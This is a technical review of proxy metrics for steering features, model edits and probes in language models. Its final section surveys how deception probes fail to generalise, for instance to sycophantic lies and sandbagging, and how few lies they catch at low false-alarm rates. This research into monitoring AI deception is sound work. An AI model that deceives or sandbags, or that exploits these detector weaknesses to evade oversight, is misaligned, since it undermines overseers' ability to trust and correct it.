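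As Liu and colleagues raised the number of features, k, from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then leveled off or fell. In a separate test on toxicity, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the score. Some of the lower-ranked features evidently did nothing or steered the model in the wrong direction.

They also built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the top 100 features, which they take as direct evidence that better combinations exist. But luck could produce the same result, because even if all 32 sets were equally good, we would expect the best to score about two standard errors above their average.

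Their own method gives stronger evidence. An autoencoder often splits one concept into several features with similar directions, and only some of these may get a high statistical score. For each high-scoring feature, the method also adds the features with the most similar decoder directions, at reduced strength. Success rose in all 24 comparisons on the two main models, by 1.4 points on average and by more than 3 points in three cases. The consistent gains suggest a real but mostly small benefit.

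### Predicting the strength a feature needs

Even a well-chosen feature needs to be applied at a suitable strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decoder directions alone can predict that strength. For each feature, they found the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature is, meaning the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest directions in the autoencoder.

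Among features that reached the threshold, more crowded ones tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 to −0.55 in five of six Gemma-2 settings and close to zero in the other, the deepest layer tested in the 2B model. It was about −0.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, and there was no relationship on Qwen3-8B.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one feature's direction also pushes along the directions of similar features, and that these neighbors add to the effect if they also promote refusal. In the setting with the strongest correlation, the neighbors of easily steered features were more closely aligned with refusal. The result might therefore not carry over to a feature whose neighbors do something unrelated.

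In one setting, crowding predicted the required strength better than a steered test on all 100 prompts at strength 1 (−0.44 against −0.34). The effect of steering weakly with a feature may be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it more strongly.

The practical gain is modest, however. In one of the Gemma-2-2B settings, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so trying those three values would be enough for nearly all of them. Khan and colleagues measured refusal by searching for typical phrases, which missed 43% of the refusals found by a separate judge. They had already removed features that hardly changed the next-token probabilities. On Llama, all 300 candidates passed that filter, which shows that a low threshold for any effect may exclude nothing.

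### Forecasting side effects

Steering with crowded features may cause more side effects, since a push that spreads to neighboring directions can also disturb things the researcher wanted to leave alone. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) found that more crowded features in GPT-2 small tended to disturb more features in a later layer (a correlation of 0.47). Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so nobody has yet shown on the same model that the features that are easiest to steer are also the least precise.

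Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral effect. Stability is high if steering with the feature changes the next-token logits similarly in different contexts. The collateral effect is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the logit change. Duan then tried to predict both measures from statistics that require no steering, such as the geometry of the directions, how often features activate together, and each direction's immediate effect on the logits.

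Duan tested the predictions by steering in new contexts with features that the statistics marked as clean or messy. Each cell gives the average for the clean group, then the messy group. Higher stability and lower collateral effects are better.

| Model | Stability | Collateral effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45 |
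| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28 |

The stability differences are statistically significant in GPT-2 and Pythia, and the collateral differences are significant in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. Llama's reduction of about a quarter is the most useful result for current practice, because the other models are smaller and Gemma's reduction is tiny. The best single predictor varied between models, so a researcher would have to steer with a sample of features and refit the predictor for each new autoencoder.

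Stability was only about 0.2 in the two larger models, even for supposedly clean features. A feature's effect in one context was a poor guide to its effect in another, so any score based on a single prompt may be unreliable. But Duan's pushes were much weaker than those used for the output score, and stronger ones may act more consistently. Duan also did not have the models write text, so these forecasts predict one proxy from another.

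### Choosing the autoencoder

A researcher has to choose an autoencoder before choosing a feature. Autoencoders for the same layer can differ in design, size and how many features are active at once. A natural choice is the autoencoder whose features are easiest to describe, and Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether such autoencoders are also better for steering.

They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, a language model described what activates a feature, then used the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. The steering score was the AxBench average over 100 features. They ranked the autoencoders by each score and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

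The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse. These figures compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they do not show whether clearly labeled features within one autoencoder steer better than its other features.

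Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that the relationship between interpretability and steering disappears (τ = −0.07) after they select features by the change in confidence. But this τ relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering score after selection. The same absolute gain is a smaller percentage for an autoencoder that already steers well, so the most interpretable autoencoders could still steer somewhat better after selection.

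### An audit of the autoencoder benchmarks

Their interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a widely used set of autoencoder tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of its metrics. By Chanin's criteria, a good metric should rise with true quality where that is known, improve as an autoencoder trains, and hardly change with the random seed. Differences between autoencoders should be much larger than the metric's own fluctuations, and the metric should rank autoencoders the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

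The six metrics measure different things:

- Sparse probing trains probes that may use only a few features, and sae-probes does the same on 113 datasets instead of five.
- Autointerp is the interpretability score that Wang, Hu and colleagues used.
- RAVEL tests whether features can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes features to stop a probe from relying on a misleading cue.
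- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes features to damage the probe for one category but not for related ones.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those runs, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by about

3.93·s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. This came to 0.008 for sae-probes, 0.016 for autointerp and 0.083 for a version of TPP whose average score was only 0.094.

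Chanin tested whether metrics track an autoencoder's true quality by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which gave him a right answer to compare against. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and measured how closely the directions they learned matched the real ones. When the probe could use 16 features, sparse probing tracked this match well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 in the tests on features the autoencoders had the capacity to learn. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it deleted 10 features and −0.64 when it deleted 500, and even at 10 it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real model.

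SCR and TPP scores also got worse as real autoencoders trained, at least when calculated by deleting many features. Chanin recommends avoiding both, along with two of RAVEL's three scores. The other scores passed, though they are less able to distinguish between autoencoders than many researchers assume. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished four very similar autoencoders, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

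As a further check, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. This check matters especially for steering, because such an autoencoder would be useless for steering by label. The table uses a smaller version of the tests, and its RAVEL score is disentanglement, which Chanin recommends.

| Metric | Normal decoder | Shuffled decoder | Chanin's advice |
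|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | Use |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | Use |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | Use |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | Use |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | Avoid |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | Avoid |

Three of the four recommended metrics did not change, because they depend only on the encoder. This helps explain why Wang, Hu and colleagues found a weak link between interpretability and steering. The interpretability score contains no direct information about the directions used to steer, though better training may improve both halves of an autoencoder and so produce some correlation.

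RAVEL is therefore the most relevant of the recommended benchmark metrics for choosing an autoencoder to steer with, although SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error also depends on the decoder, and it separated autoencoders more clearly than any of the six metrics. Chanin did not test steering, so we don't know whether choosing by RAVEL or reconstruction error would lead to a better autoencoder for steering than choosing by interpretability score.

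## Choosing and scoring edits to model weights

Most research on weight edits tries to change single facts, for instance to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Researchers have used a proxy called causal tracing to decide which layer to edit, and they usually judge the result by another proxy, tests that are easier than the questions a user would ask.

### Causal tracing

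Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations that carry a fact from the prompt to the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so the model can hardly tell what the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" drops.
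3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute the answer from this mixture.

The tracing effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

In one example on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, that would recover 43% of the loss.

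Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of a feed-forward part at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token.

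Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), therefore changes one feed-forward matrix W in a middle layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME first searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk = v

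Here K and V hold the keys and values of other facts. The constraint requires the edit to store the new fact exactly, and the minimization keeps changes to the other facts as small as possible.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended this to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. They chose the layers by tracing GPT-J twice, once normally and once with the feed-forward parts frozen so that they could not respond to the restored activation. Freezing greatly reduced the effect of restoring early layers but made less difference after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8.

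Some researchers now skip tracing and use preset layers. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a software package for model editing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) also follows EasyEdit, editing layers 4 to 8 in both a Llama and a Qwen model.

### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is easiest to change at the layers where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer for each one, separately at nine layers. Their main measure of success was

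rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to edit, when they should have been easier. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues found that, across all facts and layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

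These two percentages make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably comes mostly from poor edits at the last layer. That left little variation for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Tracing explained another 2.4 percentage points, which is still too little to guide the choice of layer. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

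Tracing did not save computation either. Tracing the 652 facts took about twelve hours on one GPU, while editing them at eight layers with one method could take about eight hours. Anyone with enough compute to trace a set of facts can therefore edit them at several layers and measure the results directly.

### An edit designed to resemble tracing

Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, in case inserting a false answer was too different from tracing. One suppressed the correct answer, one strengthened it, and one replaced it with the model's output when noise was added to the subject. The fourth, called Fact Forcing, added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and changed the weights until the model gave the correct answer anyway.

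Tracing was most closely related to success in Fact Forcing. This held mainly for edits made by fine-tuning, which here means further training with a limit on how far the weights may move. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each set of factors explained.

| Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |
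| ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| MEMIT | 34.5% | 35.4% |

The relationship was much weaker for edits that suppress or strengthen a fact, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship in Fact Forcing to its noisy input. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

### Why edits work at other layers

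Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may outweigh the contributions of several others, though this explanation remains untested. Hase and colleagues summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find it surprising because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. Both groups cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues on the order of layers, but one takes it to show that exchanging layers changes little, and the other that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

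If the conjecture is right, the tracing result for a particular fact should hardly matter for choosing among the middle layers. The low correlations are therefore evidence against using tracing to choose layers, but they fit the account of memory behind ROME quite well.

They also don't show that tracing is wrong. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation did carry information about the fact, even if its layer is a poor place to edit. Reading a property from activations likewise differs from changing it. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

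Researchers often try to confirm that they have located a fact in a model by editing that location and checking whether the model's answer changes. Since ROME succeeds at nearly every layer of GPT-J, success at one layer is little evidence that the fact is stored there. All of these results come from short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

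### Teacher forcing

The other proxy is for judging whether an edit succeeded. Suppose researchers edit a model to encode the claim that Michael Jordan plays baseball. They check whether the model answers "baseball" when asked about his sport (efficacy or reliability), whether it does so when they rephrase the question (generalization), and whether it still answers "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant's sport (specificity or locality).

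Many answers have several tokens, and researchers commonly score them with teacher forcing. At each position, the test supplies the question and all the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. For an answer with n tokens,

score = (number of positions where the correct token ranks first) / n

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but the edited model is still most likely to begin with "Albert". For simplicity, let each word be one token.

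| Position | Answer so far, supplied by the test | Model's top token | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | Albert | No |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Yes |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Yes |

The score is 67%, although the model would have written "Albert Einstein". Continuing correctly from "Wilhelm" requires very little information about the Nobel Prize.

A model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will also write the answer correctly under greedy decoding, because its own tokens match the ones the test supplies. Teacher forcing therefore inflates the score by giving credit for correct tokens after a mistake. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would average 90% on five-token answers but write only 59% of them without an error.

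Teacher forcing can greatly inflate scores even when the model hasn't been edited. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model on 1,000 facts they planned to insert. It scored 46% with teacher forcing, but only 18% of the answers it wrote itself matched the target exactly.

### From about 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets, and applied up to six editing methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each edit started from the original model and inserted the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. They scored the edits with the usual test and with a more realistic one. In the more realistic test, the prompt includes context such as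 task instructions, the model writes until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer.

Earlier studies had reported success rates of around 96%. In the realistic test on Llama 2, the average was 38.5%. The usual test still gave an average of 95.6% on QAEdit across the three models, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop. On two older benchmarks, switching to the realistic test lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8% for ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% for CounterFact.

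Results varied widely around the 38.5% average. Fine-tuning reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which keeps edits in an added memory module, reached 1.2%. The usual test also ranked the methods badly. On Llama 3, the Spearman correlation between the two tests across five methods was −0.1. The usual test ranked fine-tuning first (1.000) and GRACE second (0.999). Choosing fine-tuning would have recovered 81% of the best available result, while choosing GRACE would have recovered 3%.

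To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 questions. Each row in this table of their results keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add task instructions | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
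| Stop supplying correct tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

For every method except GRACE, the last change lowered scores the most. The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't score whatever the model writes next. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the correct "April 1st" but then wrote "ends at noon on April 2nd".

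How much each shortcut affects the score depends on the rest of the test. Without task instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points and left fine-tuning's unchanged, but letting the models continue lowered their scores by 48 and 80 points, respectively. In some of these failures, the problem was more that the model didn't stop than that it got the fact wrong. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which a product might fix by cutting off repeated text.

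Real use also involves more than one edit. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the QAEdit questions correctly in the realistic test. The usual test also showed this collapse, with scores of at most 11%.

Some newer work reports both kinds of score. Jung and colleagues compared their method, GLIME, with the earlier AlphaEdit after thousands of edits to Llama 3.1. On one dataset, GLIME and AlphaEdit scored almost the same with teacher forcing, at 0.937 and 0.912. When the model wrote its own answers, GLIME scored 0.830 and AlphaEdit 0.604.

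### Comparing the likelihood of two answers

CounterFact normally uses a different shortcut. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The prompt does not list the two answers, and the model does not generate any text.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) found that this multiple-choice scoring favors MEMIT. The paper compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and with two methods that leave the weights unchanged and put new facts in the prompt. One includes all the new facts, and the other retrieves the four most relevant. The table shows accuracy on CounterFact with GPT-J, for 16 new facts at a time.

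| Scoring | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier of two answers | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| Teacher forcing | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.312 | 0.356 |
| Answer appears in generated text | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.462 | 0.442 |

On both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, MEMIT ranks first by likelihood, last with teacher forcing and third in generated text. The unedited GPT-J scored 0.200 in generated text, so picking MEMIT by its likelihood score would have achieved 84% of the best available gain. On GPT-2 XL, it would have achieved 58%.

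A likelihood comparison covers only two of the model's possible answers. Suppose an edit lowers "Pittsburgh" from 30% to 1% and raises "Paris" from 0.1% to 2%. The edit passes because "Paris" is now more likely than "Pittsburgh", but the model will probably write something else.

Searching generated text for the expected answer can also produce false matches. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", where the expected answer was Rome, a model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The search counted this as correct. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches become more common when the text is longer than about 30 tokens.

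### Edited facts in a multiple-choice question

An edited model that writes the new answer may not choose it from a list. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 3 with each of three recent editors. They then showed the model the old and new answers and asked it to choose from memory. One version of the test added "uncertain" as a third option. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Written answer matches exactly | Chooses the new answer |
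|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

After edits with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model often wrote the new answer but did not choose it. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that such edits make the model reproduce the target text without replacing what it had learned. AlphaEdit mostly passed the test.

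The results clearly show that some edits work in one format and fail in another. The multiple-choice question is also a proxy, so it may not reveal what the model really "believes". In Raj's steering experiments, the hallucination vectors worked in multiple choice and failed in written answers, the reverse of what happened with RLEdit. If users will only ask open questions, the written answers are the better guide. An edit that must work with many kinds of prompt should pass both tests.

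### Damage to unrelated facts

An edit should also leave other facts unchanged, but the usual specificity tests may miss most of the damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the unedited Llama 3 on 2,000 unrelated questions from ZsRE. The model agreed with the dataset's answer only about a third of the time, and the other questions can hardly show that an edit preserved knowledge, because the model didn't have that knowledge to begin with. Teacher forcing hid this problem by giving similar scores on the questions where the model agreed (40.6%) and the others (37.6%).

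They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once with different levels of protection for other facts. In a simplified form, MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ to minimize

Σ‖(W + Δ)k_i − m_i‖² + λ·Σ‖Δk_j‖²

The first sum covers the new facts, with keys k_i and desired values m_i. The second covers a sample of other keys whose outputs should stay the same, so a larger λ protects those outputs more. Liu and colleagues compared the usual specificity scores with a simpler measure, the share of unrelated questions for which the edits leave the model's top next token unchanged. All scores are percentages.

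| λ | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, usual score | ZsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (typical) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, going from the strongest protection to the weakest lowered the usual score by less than 3 points but lowered agreement on the top token by 21 points. On ZsRE, editing raised the usual score even though it changed the top token on most questions.

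A model's top token can change without the model losing a fact. The model may now begin with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts", or give a bare answer where it used to write a full sentence. Thousands of edits with short answers could well cause the shift to bare answers, and that shift might also explain why the usual score rose on ZsRE. The new measure detects changes reliably, but finding the harmful ones still requires reading or grading complete answers.

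It can still distinguish between editors that the usual scores do not. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than MEMIT on the usual measure (45.3% against 43.3%), but the top token stayed the same on only 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. Gu and colleagues also found that Llama 3 did worse on general benchmarks as they made more edits with AlphaEdit. The editor that did best in their multiple-choice test may therefore also have considerably damaged the model's other abilities.

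## Choosing probes that will be used as detectors

A probe trained only to monitor a model has to detect a behavior such as lying in situations its training data did not cover, but its direction doesn't have to work for steering. Developers can't fully measure detection in new situations before they use the probe, so they often choose one by its score on held-out data that resembles its training data. For deception, this proxy has often been a poor predictor of how well a probe works in new situations.

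### How a random split rewards shortcuts

If a researcher randomly splits a dataset, training a probe on 80% and testing it on the other 20%, both parts will have the same quirks. If most lies in the dataset contain the words "I do not know" and few honest answers do, a probe that responds only to those words will do well on both parts. On a dataset where the model lies by inventing excuses and uses those words when it honestly doesn't know, the same probe will rank honest answers above lies, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5.

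This problem occurs in Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It includes replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Llama 3.3 70B, denials make up 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

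A probe can also use the format of a prompt as a shortcut. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Devbunova also rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and added test prompts that read like conversation. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the probe labeled as a test.

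| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize the format. Training a second probe on all four kinds mostly fixed this, but Devbunova tested it on a random split of the same four sources. The second probe may partly have learned to recognize the dataset that supplied all the conversational test prompts.

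Testing on a new topic doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. But all the lie prompts used the same role-play template, and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. As *Rift* notes, the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

Paired data can also leak between the training and test sets. If a dataset contains each question twice, with opposite answers, a random split can put one copy in each set. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both copies in the same set, because a probe could otherwise exploit the shared text. This doesn't prevent a probe from exploiting a template that runs through the whole dataset.

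### From one kind of lie to another

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested an off-the-shelf deception probe on Gemma 2 9B. The training method comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who gave a model the same factual statement twice as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations, excluding those on the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the statement is true.

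This probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. For each dataset, Natarajan and colleagues also trained a new probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

The activations in each dataset clearly contain information that separates lies from honest answers and that the standard probe misses. But the new probes benefited from a random split, so some of that information may be shortcuts. The 0.993 is a ceiling for a probe trained on the dataset, and a good general lie detector might well score lower.

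Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B playing characters with a reason to lie, and tested it in three new settings. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model, acting as a trader, had to confirm that it had not used inside information, 0.706 when the model reported on a trade that used inside information, and 0.606 when the model deliberately did badly on some tasks (sandbagging).

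They then took the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most and trained new probes on only those directions, using data from each new setting. These probes reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The comparison with the transferred probe is not exact, because that probe used the full activations. Still, the 100 directions evidently contain the information needed in all three settings, and the role-play probe used a combination that does not transfer.

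Yoo and Skapars found a better combination by using labeled examples from each new setting to pick between 7 and 15 of the 100 directions. They still trained the probe only on role-play, but its AUROC rose to about 0.93 for trade reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. Knowing which directions the original probe had weighted most heavily did not help in finding this subset.

The search is harder without labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples for each direction and rate how useful that direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Using the 19 top-rated directions raised the AUROC to 0.881 for trade reports, but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

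Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked well on the other four. But on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's, they scored about 0.55, close to chance. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

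They also found that one number almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98). For a probe w_A trained elsewhere and a probe w_B trained on the new kind of data, it is

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the new data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. If w_B separates lies from truths almost perfectly, another probe whose scores rise and fall with it will do well too. The measure helps explain failures, but it can't predict them for a kind of deception that nobody has labeled, because w_B requires labels.

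Training a probe on more kinds of lies reduces the drop in performance on new datasets but doesn't eliminate it. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on five others. Training on every dataset except the one used for testing raised the average on unseen datasets to 0.850. Ying and colleagues' joint probe had an easier test because its training data included examples of every kind of lie in the test.

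Another approach avoids training on lies. Al Zami and colleagues had the model play deceptive and honest characters and used the mean difference between the two as a detector. This direction transferred better than single-dataset probes on three of four models, with an average AUROC of 0.916 on Llama. But on lies and honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", its AUROC was 0.721, within the range of random directions. A detector can therefore transfer well across datasets and still depend partly on wording.

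### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. That threshold usually has to be high, because nearly all replies are honest and each false alarm takes up someone's time. The false-positive rate is the share of honest replies that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of deceptive replies that it flags.

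Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. They trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B with honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on two other deception datasets. The last two columns combine the results from those two datasets.

| Probe and tokens used | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, new data | Detection rate, new data |
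|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Mean difference, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 1.000 | 0.685 | 5.5% |

Three probes all score 1.000 on familiar data, but on new data, at a 1% false-positive rate, one catches four times as many lies as another. Flagging replies at random would catch 1% of the lies. The exact rates are uncertain because 1% of the roughly 400 honest replies is only about four replies.

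Most of the loss came from the new dataset in which the model's answers differ between the two versions. No probe scored above 0.706 there. In the other new dataset, AI Liar, the answer is the same in both versions and only the instructions differ, as in the training data. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on that dataset.

To see what these rates mean in use, suppose a model writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. If π is the share of replies that are deceptive, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

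share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

| Detection rate | Deceptive replies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | about 2 | 999 | 0.2% |
| 7.5% | 7 or 8 | 999 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

Even if a detector caught every deceptive reply, ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false. On a test set where half the replies are deceptive, 88% of the 7.5% detector's alarms would be real, because deception is 500 times as common there.

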